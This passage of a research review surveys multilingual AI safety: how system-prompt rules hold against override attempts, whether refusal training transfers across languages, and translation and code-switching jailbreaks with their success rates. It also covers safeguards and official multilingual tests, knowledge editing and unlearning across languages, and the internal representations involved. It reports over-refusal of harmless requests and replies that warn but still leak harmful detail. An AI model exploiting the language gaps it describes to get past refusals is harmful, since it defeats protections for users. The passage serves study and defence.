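More explicit wording can help. McCauley and colleagues tested one set of rules at several levels of strictness. Models followed a plainly stated system prompt over the user 78.3% of the time, and 93.2% of the time when the prompt also included instructions to ignore attempts to override the rule and closed off some ways around it. That 14.9-point gain is far larger than the average effect of a language difference in XIH-Bench, although the two studies used different models and tasks. Warnings about tool output helped less consistently. The most detailed warning raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

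## Do refusals trained in one language hold in others?

A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, not in the conversation. If a model was trained in English to refuse to explain how to build a weapon, it will refuse the same request in Slovak only if that training also affects its replies to Slovak requests.

Developers often train refusals with pairs of replies to the same harmful request, one that refuses and one that complies. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Oh and colleagues used to teach a model which language to reply in, adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

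−log σ(β × [r(refusal) − r(compliance)])

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely a reply has become since training began, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The quantity shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the compliant reply. The formula does not refer to language, so training on English pairs will change Slovak replies only if the model processes harmful requests similarly in both languages.

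### The gap in older and newer models

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that safety training worked less well in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) put 200 plainly worded harmful requests to six models in ten languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from that period, gave unsafe replies to 6% of the requests in English and 54% in Bengali. GPT-4o's rate stayed between 3% and 8% in every language.

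Safety guardrails are no longer always weakest in low-resource languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 configurations failed most often in English. That count overstates how common this is, because many configurations are the same model at different randomness settings, and 16 of the 22 belong to xAI's Grok family. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed incomprehension, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. GPT models still tended to do worst in Swahili or Javanese.

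*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translation alone no longer reliably gets harmful requests past the safeguards of commercial models.

### Retraining models that had lost their refusals

A finished model's safety training may have covered more than one language, so testing the model doesn't show what training in English alone would achieve. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) instead started with versions of Llama 8B and 70B that no longer refused most requests they would originally have refused, because other developers had deleted a direction in the internal activations tied to refusing. These models gave harmful replies to 59% and 68% of the test requests. The researchers then retrained them with DPO on data in one or more of twelve European languages.

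They trained the smaller model in a separate run for each language, using 2,889 pairs each time. They tested each resulting model on 1,400 harmful requests per language, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful for some of these runs.

| Trained only in | Tested in English | Spanish | Italian | Polish | Latvian | Average of all 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
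| No retraining | 74.7 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 79.0 | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 23.8 | 8.3 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 19.6 | 8.1 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 18.1 | 33.0 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

Every training run made the model safer in every language, but how much safer depended heavily on the direction of transfer. After training in English, 6.2% of replies in Latvian were harmful, while after training in Latvian, 35.0% of replies in English were. In seven of the eleven other languages, including Latvian and Polish, training in English left fewer harmful replies than training in the test language.

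Latvian training more likely transferred poorly because the model knows the language less well, and so learns less from Latvian text, than because the data was poor. In a manual check of 100 pairs per language, 63 of the supposedly harmful replies were actually harmful in Latvian, the same number as in French, which transferred well.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that refusals transfer better between related languages, but the results among Romance languages are mixed. Models trained in Spanish or Portuguese gave about 2% harmful replies in the other language. The French-trained model did worst in Italian, with 13.4% harmful replies, and the Portuguese-trained model gave 13.9% in Italian. A developer therefore can't assume that a refusal will carry over between two languages just because they are closely related.

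### Refusing in the wrong language

As a side effect, English-only training made the 8B model less likely to answer requests in the language of the request, at least in some languages. The share of Slovak requests it answered in Slovak fell from 73.8% to 23.4%. The equivalent share also fell to 40.8% for Czech and 44.6% for German, but stayed above 99% for Spanish. Training in another single language could be just as disruptive. The German-trained model answered only 17.0% of German requests in German.

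A model that refuses in the wrong language still withholds the harmful answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest rate of harmful responses among the ordinary models in the study, under 2% in every language, and its refusals were nearly always the same English sentence. But a Slovak speaker who can't read English won't learn why the model refused or where to get help.

The side effect also makes the transfer harder to interpret, because the small model may refuse Slovak requests partly by switching to a language in which its refusals are stronger. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language, and English-only training worked less well for it, leaving 13.5% of its replies harmful in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian.

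In Slovak, the slip could account for most of the difference between the two models. If all of the 8B model's harmful replies were in Slovak, they would make up about 15.5% of its Slovak replies, close to the larger model's rate. The same calculation for Slovenian gives at most 4.8%, far below the larger model's 19.8%, so something else must also differ between the models.

Krasnodębska and colleagues then compared four mixtures of training data. The last two columns give the average percentage of harmful replies across the twelve languages.

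| Training data | Pairs | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The study's text describes the twelve-language mixture as safest for both models, but these figures show that only for the 70B model, where no language is above 1.5%. The mixture also contains twelve times as many examples as the English set, so the improvement could come from more data as well as from more languages. A fair test would use the same number of examples in each set.

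Refusal training may also have made the models less useful. On short everyday writing tasks, the 8B model's average correctness score in the low-resource languages fell from 2.05 to 1.14 out of 5 after English-only training, and to 1.71 after training on all twelve languages. The 70B model's score fell from 4.15 to 3.48 and 3.31, respectively. The training data contained only harmful requests, so it had no examples of requests the models should help with.

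Whether safety training in English or a few large languages is enough for refusals to hold in others depends on the model and the test. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after safety training on high-resource languages alone, 1.16% of Gemma-2-9B's replies and 5.88% of Qwen3-8B's were harmful on a multilingual benchmark. On MultiJail, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, the figure for Qwen3-8B was still 23.39%.

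### Refusing versus failing to understand

A model that misreads a harmful request may give an irrelevant reply. Such replies make the model look safe if a test counts only harmful replies, but dangerous if it counts everything except a refusal as compliance. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) uses the second method and reports that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92.0% in Tajik. Some of the Tajik replies counted as compliance may therefore have been irrelevant rather than harmful.

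*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into three groups instead. A reply is "refused" if the model explicitly declines, "jailbroken" if it substantially provides the harmful help, and "deflected" if it does neither. The benchmark covers seven African languages, and human translators corrected the prompts. The table compares percentages for English with the average for six of those languages.

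| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
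| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |

On average, refusals fell by 15.4 percentage points in the African languages, but harmful replies rose by only 1.4 points. Deflections accounted for the rest of the change. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, since its harmful replies more than doubled.

Akinode and colleagues attribute most deflections to the model not understanding the request. Results on harmless requests support this: Haiku's deflection rate was 12% in English and 46% in Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba. But Gemini deflected 21.9% of harmful requests in English, which it surely understood, so some deflections may be polite ways of avoiding a request. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model understood the request. GPT-5.2 refused 72 of 100 harmless English requests that resembled harmful ones, so it may often have been reacting to alarming words.

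The small rise in harmful replies is also less certain than it looks, because GPT-4.1 scored the replies. When native speakers labelled 1,500 of them, GPT-4.1's scores matched their majority verdict 79.8% of the time in Swahili and 57.0% in Amharic. The native speakers labelled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's replies harmful, compared with 9.3% under GPT-4.1's scoring of the full set. The automatic scores may well understate the harm, although the native speakers saw replies to only 50 requests per language, and those requests could have been harder than average.

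### Requests that mix languages

Code-switching sometimes makes refusals more likely. When *TukaBench* requests mixed an African language with English, all six models in the published comparison gave fewer harmful replies on average than when requests were entirely in the African language. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most. Its harmful replies fell by 7.9 points and its deflections by 15.4, so its refusals rose by about 23 points. The English words presumably helped it understand the request.

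Models seem to refuse harmful requests less often when the requests mix two languages other than English than when they mix English with another language. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on spoken harmful requests in five European languages. The models refused 81.5% of single-language requests, 79.3% of those that mixed English with another language, and 69.8% of those that mixed two other languages. More frequent deflection accounted for about three-fifths of the drop from 81.5% to 69.8%, while harmful replies rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. The single-language average includes English, usually the safest language, so part of the difference may come from the absence of English rather than from mixing.

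None of these experiments changes language between messages. If a user chats in English and then makes a harmful request in Yoruba, the best guess is that the model will refuse about as often as it does in a conversation entirely in Yoruba, perhaps more often if the earlier English helps it interpret the request. If the model has just refused a request in Spanish and the user repeats it in English, both the model's training and the refusal already in the conversation favor refusing again.

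### Extra safeguards and official tests

Companies can add safeguards beyond trained refusals. Atil and colleagues tested two in ten languages. The first was a prompt telling the model to check the safety of its own reply. For plainly worded requests, the prompt removed at least 90% of GPT-4o's few unsafe replies in every language. It removed 52% of Llama 3.1 70B's unsafe replies in English but only 22% in Bengali, where the model needed the safeguard more. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the rate of unsafe replies in English from 11.5% to 27.5%.

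The second safeguard was a small classifier that blocks bad replies after the model has written them. Atil and colleagues trained it on replies from Qwen2.5-7B. On other models' replies to plain requests, one version caught 89% of the bad ones, but 45% of the replies it flagged were acceptable.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a multilingual test that governments ran jointly, led by Singapore's AI safety institute. The test covered English and nine other languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and used two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Both models usually scored lower in other languages than in English, and their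 scores stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. On privacy, however, each model scored lower in English than in its best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override earlier instructions or extract secrets. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. This result is hard to attribute to a failure of refusal training because the testers put the operator's instructions and the attack in a single message, so the model couldn't use the message's source to decide which instruction had priority.

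Reviewers in several languages also saw models give a warning and then supply part of the harmful information. The automatic judge often accepted such replies because of the warning. Its verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, so poor automatic scoring isn't confined to low-resource languages.

The Frontier Model Forum represents leading AI developers. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledges that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. It also says nobody yet knows whether failures outside English come from the model, the filters around it, or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because more refusal training won't fix a filter that doesn't work in Yoruba.

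## Does a correction to the model itself made in one language reach the others?

A correction that a user types into a conversation remains in the model's input after the language changes. A developer who wants to correct what the model tells everyone may have to change its weights instead, and that correction reaches Chinese speakers, for example, only if the new weights also change the model's answers to questions asked in Chinese.

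Suppose a model learned from text written before Britain's 2024 election and still says that the Conservative Party is in government. Its developer corrects the model in English so that it says Labour. A user who asks in Chinese may still get the old answer, and someone who asks in both languages may get conflicting answers.

### How developers write a fact into the weights

Knowledge editing changes a specific fact in a trained model by altering its weights. One widely studied family of methods, locate-then-edit, treats a weight matrix W inside the model as a lookup table. When the model reads "the United Kingdom", one of its layers produces a vector k, the key. Multiplying the key by W gives another vector, the value, which influences the answer. ROME, an early method of this kind, would make the English correction in four steps:

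1. Choose a layer and record the key k_en that the English question produces at the end of the subject's name.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Labour".
3. Compute the residual r_en = v* − W·k_en, which is the change that the layer's output needs.
4. Add a matrix ΔW to W so that the English key now produces v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The formula for the last step is:

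ΔW = r_en · (k_enᵀ C⁻¹) / (k_enᵀ C⁻¹ k_en)

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying ΔW by the English key gives exactly r_en, so the English answer changes as intended.

The Chinese question produces its own key, k_zh. Multiplying ΔW by that key gives α·r_en, where

α = (k_enᵀ C⁻¹ k_zh) / (k_enᵀ C⁻¹ k_en)

If the two keys are the same, α is 1 and the whole correction carries over to the Chinese answer. If they have little in common, α is close to 0 and the Chinese answer probably doesn't change.

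Two later methods build on this one. MEMIT writes many facts at once, and AlphaEdit limits the change to directions that barely affect the model's existing knowledge.

### Edits that stay in one language

*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) tests how well edits carry over between Chinese and English. Most earlier tests translated English datasets, which contain many obscure foreign names and few of the people and places that matter in Chinese. Here, a language model instead drafted 1,010 entries in Chinese, with English versions, and bilingual reviewers checked them. Chinese literature is the largest of the 24 subject areas. Each edit replaces a true answer with a false one, such as "industrial manufacturing" for the main economic form of medieval Europe, so the model is unlikely to have given the new answer before the edit.

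The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, in per cent, after MEMIT wrote 1,000 of these facts into it.

| Language of the edits | Questions in Chinese | Questions in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 |

Edits made in English with MEMIT probably have little effect on a model's answers in Chinese, even though it scores almost 50% there. The scoring compares answers token by token, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. Hu and colleagues give no scores from before the edits, but another method they tested, PMET, left Llama 3 at 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the edits were in. If an unedited model would score roughly the same, MEMIT's edits in either language had almost no effect in the other.

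Hu and colleagues also found that the weight changes from the Chinese and English edits had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.04, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. Editing in both languages at once produced almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, with a similarity above 0.97 between the combined change and that sum. They conclude that the edits don't interfere with each other. A developer could then correct a fact in both languages, or give the model a different answer in each.

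The additivity may result more from MEMIT's formula than from how the model stores facts. The formula adds up a contribution from every fact, then adjusts the total for the keys in C and the keys of the edited facts. If Chinese and English keys overlap little, the joint edit will almost automatically be close to the sum of the separate edits.

"Without interfering" also overstates the results. In Mistral 7B, MEMIT's Chinese edits left accuracy in Chinese at 7.0%, far below the 33.9% after English edits. Editing in both languages left it at 6.7%, so the damage from the Chinese edits persisted. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 reached 65.0% in English after English edits but only 19.6% after edits in both languages. Editing in both languages involved twice as many edits, which may account for part of that loss.

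### Too little change, or change in the wrong direction

A November 2026 study by Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, examined why edits made in one language fail to carry over to others. The researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in English and asked about the same facts in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. When they edited Llama with a method called AlphaEdit, the success rate was 97.0% in English and 89.6% in German, but only 54% to 59% in the other three languages.

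One cause is that the edit barely changes the other language's representation. For German, α reached about 0.4 in the best layer. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, so the edit changed the representations of those questions less than a tenth as much as it changed the English question's.

The other cause is that the change points in the wrong direction. To measure this, Verma and colleagues compared the English residual r_en with r_zh, the residual for an edit made directly in Chinese. They split r_zh into a part that runs along the English residual, γ·r_en, and a part at right angles to it, r⊥. An English edit can supply only the first part. The gap that remains is r_zh − α·r_en, and its size relative to the English residual is given by:

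(gap / |r_en|)² = (γ − α)² + (|r⊥| / |r_en|)²

For Chinese questions in layer 20 of Llama, γ was 0.297, α was 0.086 and the relative length of r⊥ was 0.966. The two terms are therefore about 0.04 and 0.93. Even if the right amount of the English change had reached the Chinese questions, about 95% of the squared gap would have remained.

Choosing a better layer did not solve this. When the researchers picked the most favourable of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts, r⊥ was still 0.77 to 0.80 times as long as the English residual. They also could not predict the missing part from the English edit, since English residuals explained less than 4% of the variation in the residuals for any other language.

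The geometry predicts the model's answers less well than one might expect from these numbers. More than one value vector can make a model say "Labour" in Chinese, so an English edit might work without matching the vector a Chinese edit would produce. In Llama, the size of the gap correlated only weakly (rank correlation 0.11 to 0.22) with how much worse the English edit did than an edit in the question's language.

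### Why aligning the languages did not reliably help

If the English edit fails because Chinese keys differ from English ones, making the keys more alike should help. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 so that the same subject produced similar activations in two languages and different subjects produced dissimilar ones. They then repeated the English edits with ROME.

| Language of the question | α before | α after | Length of r⊥ before | Length of r⊥ after | Successful edits before | Successful edits after |
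| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

Far more of the English change now reached the other languages, but it still pointed in much the same wrong direction. The ideal amount is α = γ, and γ was only 0.22 to 0.49 after the alignment, so α went from too low to too high in all four languages. For Chinese, it went from 0.21 below the ideal to 0.28 above it.

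This explains the lack of a consistent benefit but not the pattern across languages. Going by these averages, the overall gap shrank slightly for German, where fewer edits succeeded, and grew for Urdu, where more did. The alignment also lowered accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 4 to 8 points in every language.

The study covers two fairly small models, short factual answers and one family of editing methods. Verma and colleagues warn that a safety correction that works in one language might fail in another, but they did not test any safety corrections.

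### Giving the model the correction with each question

One method with much better results across languages is to train the model to use a correction that it receives along with the question, instead of writing each fact into the weights (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*). In the British example, the model would get the English statement about Labour with the Chinese question and have to answer in Chinese.

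In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples that pair a correction with a question, often in the other language. Some questions are unrelated to the correction, so the model also learns when to ignore it. The second stage teaches the model to prefer answers properly written in the language of the question.

In the main test, Llama 2 7B was corrected in English, questioned in Chinese, and scored on how closely its answers matched the expected ones. It scored 94.8 with this method, 49.9 with ROME and 52.1 with MEMIT. The last two scores probably reflect almost no transfer, because a weak fine-tuning method that hardly changed the English answers scored 51.8 in Chinese.

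ROME has to store the fact in the weights, whereas Wu and colleagues' model gets the answer in its input, so the comparison favors their model. LTE, an earlier method that also supplies the correction with the question, is a fairer comparison. It scored 76.9, the same as Wu and colleagues' method without the cross-lingual training examples, so those examples seem to add about 18 points.

The gain extended beyond the two training languages, English and Chinese. With English corrections, the model scored 89.7 in Thai, compared with 62.0 for LTE, and averaged 90.2 over twelve languages, compared with 79.4. But while the model had become better at repeating a correction in another language, it was generally no better at reasoning from it. On questions whose answers follow from the corrected fact, it averaged 60.7, slightly below LTE's 62.0.

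Wu and colleagues tested only two 7-billion-parameter models. The training lowered Llama 2's scores on two English common-sense tests by about 5 points each, although it greatly improved the model's weak Chinese. A company with thousands of corrections would also need software to find the right one for each question, so the problems with searching across languages described earlier would return.

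The result is encouraging for someone who changes language mid-conversation. If the model has already said in English that Labour is in government, that reply is part of the input when the user asks again in Chinese. That earlier reply could then have the same effect as a supplied correction, even if the edit to the weights works only in English. The editing tests ask each question on its own, so they may overstate how often such a user would get contradictory answers.

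### Removing a fact instead of replacing it

Most research on unlearning across languages uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model about all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from this training.

Two studies from January 2026 concluded that removing facts from a model in one language mostly leaves them intact in others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya Expanse 8B facts about authors in ten languages, then removed the facts about two of them in one language at a time. In one example, after removal in English, the model gave a wrong answer in English about an author's literary prize but still named the correct prize in French.

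There were exceptions, which depended on the language in which the removal was done. Removal in Russian cut the probability of the correct English answers to 0.20 of its earlier level, while removal in English cut the probability of the correct Russian answers only to 0.38. These ratios are averages per token, so the drop for a whole answer is larger. For a ten-token answer, a ratio of 0.38 per token makes the exact wording more than 10,000 times less likely. The model may still give that answer if every alternative is even less likely.

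Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, applied a stricter test to several models. A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference (p > 0.1) between its behaviour on the removed facts and that of a model that never learned them. Most methods failed when the facts were removed in English and the questions were in Spanish, but only UNLEARN, the researchers' own method, had passed when the questions were in English.

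Even so, the size of the failures points to a real language gap. With Llama 3, the FLAT method nearly passed in English, with a p-value of 0.084, but its p-value in Spanish was about 10⁻¹². Other failures are harder to interpret because a model that has broken down also fails the test. Gradient ascent, which makes the correct answers less likely, reduced Llama 3's measured usefulness to zero. Such a model may produce none of the facts, but it still fails because it behaves very differently from one that never learned them.

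With UNLEARN, removal in English passed the test in Spanish and Italian. In Llama 3, it failed for Hindi in its usual script (0.040) but passed for Hindi in Latin letters (0.174), so the script seems to matter separately from the language.

### Why other studies found more transfer

Shao, Jin and colleagues reported much stronger effects in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (September 2026). They taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about events more recent than the model, again in ten languages. They paired each fact to remove with a similar fact to keep, so a fact about Hurricane Helene might be paired with one about Hurricane Milton. Before unlearning, the model gave exactly the right answer about 70% of the time.

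After a method called negative preference optimization was used to remove facts from a model in one language, the model answered questions about those facts correctly 0.6% of the time in that language and 3.3% in the other nine. A model that had never learned the facts scored 7.4%, so the removal had apparently reached every language. But accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep also fell in the other nine languages, from 70.1% to 28.3%, while it stayed at 68.4% in the language of the removal. In the other languages, accuracy fell 67 points on the facts to remove and 42 points on the facts to keep, so much of the apparent transfer may be damage to related knowledge. One likely reason is that the training examples meant to protect the facts to keep were only in the language of the removal.

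Transfer was again stronger in one direction. With a method called gradient difference, removing facts in English left almost no trace of them in Bengali (a textual overlap of 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1), while removing them in Bengali left an overlap of 0.519 in English. The researchers also tried to confine forgetting to one language, but none of the six methods worked.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, June 2026) separately varied the language in which a model was taught facts, the language used to remove them, and the language of the question. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's scores, from 0 to 100, on questions asked in the language in which it had learned the facts. The last five columns give the change in score after removal in each language.

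| Taught and asked in | Before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Removing facts in the language they were taught in nearly always worked. Among the twenty other combinations, only two lowered the score by more than 30 points, and in both the removal was in English. Facts taught in Chinese survived removal in every other language. Xiang and colleagues emphasise that transfer varies and is stronger between languages that share a script or family. For most language pairs, though, their figures are close to the January finding that forgetting stays within one language. The large effects of removal in English on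 facts taught in German and Turkish are probably real transfer, because scores on the facts the model was supposed to keep hardly changed.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B the TOFU facts in English, made it unlearn the facts about two authors, and then asked about those authors in seven other languages. Measured leakage was only 2.95% when the questions were plainly translated. Forgetting in English may have carried over almost completely, or the model may rarely have been able to answer in those languages in the first place. Xiang and colleagues' results support the second explanation, because their Qwen model scored only 10 to 15 in the other languages after learning the facts in English, before any unlearning. Without a similar baseline for the Llama model, the 2.95% is weak evidence of transfer.

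Shao and colleagues and *Multilingual Amnesia* both taught the facts in all ten of their languages, so the language of teaching cannot explain why their results differ. The strength of the intervention is a more likely cause. *Multilingual Amnesia* removed 40 question-and-answer pairs about two authors, and the facts meant to be kept were damaged less in other languages than in the language of the removal. Shao and colleagues used a benchmark with 800 facts to remove across its two settings. Negative preference optimization also lowered their model's accuracy on a general reading test in ten languages from 80.9% to 56.7%. The models and measures differed too, so only an experiment that varied the number of removed facts and held the rest constant could settle this.

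A developer who needs a fact removed in every language should therefore remove it in several and check both the removed facts and similar ones in each. Lizzo and Heck left out one language at a time and found that removing information in all the others worked better in the left-out language than removing it in a single language. Even then, the information may only be suppressed, since Gupta and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both recovered much of what their models had seemed to forget.

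### Changing a habit instead of a fact

Broad changes in behaviour may cross languages more easily than changes to single facts. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also trained Aya in English to choose "Unknown" instead of stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions about nationality. The share of stereotyped answers fell substantially in all ten languages. By contrast, the same model often kept an author's biography in one language after losing it in another.

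To forget an author, the model must change its answers to a few specific questions, whereas to prefer "Unknown" it must learn one response to many questions. Without an extra training term to limit this preference, the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions.

A trained refusal is more like this preference than like a biography, which may be why Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals taught in English took effect in eleven other languages. The failures of fact editing are therefore weak evidence that refusals will fail to transfer. They are more relevant when a developer corrects one piece of dangerous or outdated advice, such as the maximum dose of a medicine, and tests the new answer only in English.

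## What inside the model carries a rule from one language to another?

When a user sets a four-word limit in Spanish and then asks a question in English, the limit is still in the model's input. Something inside the model has to connect "cuatro palabras" with the length of an English reply. Researchers can partly explain how that could happen, but most of their evidence comes from single words and refusals, not from instructions like this one.

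A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the activation, partly by using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the activation of the latest token determines which token the model is likely to write next.

### Shared concepts in the middle layers

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, summarise a common account of multilingual models in which early layers map words to concepts that languages share, middle layers work on those concepts, and late layers turn the result into words in one language.

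The four-word limit might pass through the stages like this. The example is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these steps.

1. In the early layers, the Spanish instruction activates the concepts of a maximum, the number four and words, much as an English instruction would. The English question activates the concept of relativity.
2. In the middle layers, the model combines the limit with the question and plans a very short answer.
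3. In the late layers, the model picks English words for that answer.

The account doesn't quite fit this rule. The same phrase can take more words in Spanish than in English, so the model can't determine whether an answer is short enough until it has selected a language.

Evidence for shared concepts comes from activation patching. Researchers save some of a model's activations on one text and paste them over the corresponding activations while the model processes another. If the output changes, the pasted activations must have carried whatever caused the change.

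In one example, Körner and colleagues asked a model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. They pasted in an average of activations from prompts asking for translations of "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. The model wrote "moulin", French for "mill". None of the "mill" prompts involved French, so the pasted activations must have carried the concept in a form the model could put into French.

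Körner and colleagues repeated this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. From early in training, for most language pairs, the model produced the pasted-in noun about as often as it got that noun right in ordinary translation, or more often. Activations from prompts that copied English words worked no better for Russian and Chinese output than the averages from other languages, so the shared concept doesn't seem to be just the English word.

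Some of the apparent improvement came from resolving ambiguous words. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the model's normal translation was sometimes "avocado" when the dataset expected "lawyer". Few languages use one word for both, so averaging over several languages removed the ambiguity.

These experiments used only nouns, and the model wasn't trained to follow instructions. A limit on a reply the model hasn't written yet is much more complicated to carry across languages than the idea of a mill.

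### Does the shared stage depend on English?

Most large models learn mainly from English text, so their "shared concepts" could really be English ones. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one further model was trained without English.

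A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates the computations in a model's layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses many features, but each feature can contribute to several later layers. Researchers can therefore trace a feature's influence towards the output.

Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all five). In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, so layers with shared features can develop without English.

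The researchers call the shared stage an architectural property, but it may appear only in models with enough layers, because their four-layer models didn't show the pattern. Their own models had at most about 178 million parameters, though Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model from Meta, behaved similarly.

Each language had a small group of late-layer features that were active on at least half of its tokens. Turning off one language's features and turning on another's made the right word in the new language much more likely, but getting the model to rank that word first usually took further adjustments.

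Even if a shared stage doesn't require English, English can still have a special role in models that learned mostly from it. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They saved the activation of the prompt's last token in the successful run and pasted it into the failing run, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, they found three separate steps:

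- At layers 15 and 16, the pasted activation could switch the output to English. It made no difference whether the activation came from the same passage or an unrelated one, so it carried a preference for English and nothing detectable about the content.
- At layer 17, content began to transfer. In a multiple-choice reading test, pasting from a run that had answered the same question correctly in another language raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Pasting from a different question left accuracy near chance.
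- Only around layer 24 did the model settle on a particular language other than English.

Two other models went through the steps in the same order, at different layers. The experiment changed only the activation at the prompt's last token, so it shows when information reaches that token. The model may have worked out the content earlier, at other tokens.

If models choose the content and the language of a reply in partly separate steps, one can go wrong without the other. This could explain why Claude Opus 4.5, in the language-switching experiment, usually kept answering in the foreign language after the user returned to English but lost little accuracy. No published work has examined Claude's layers during such a switch, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

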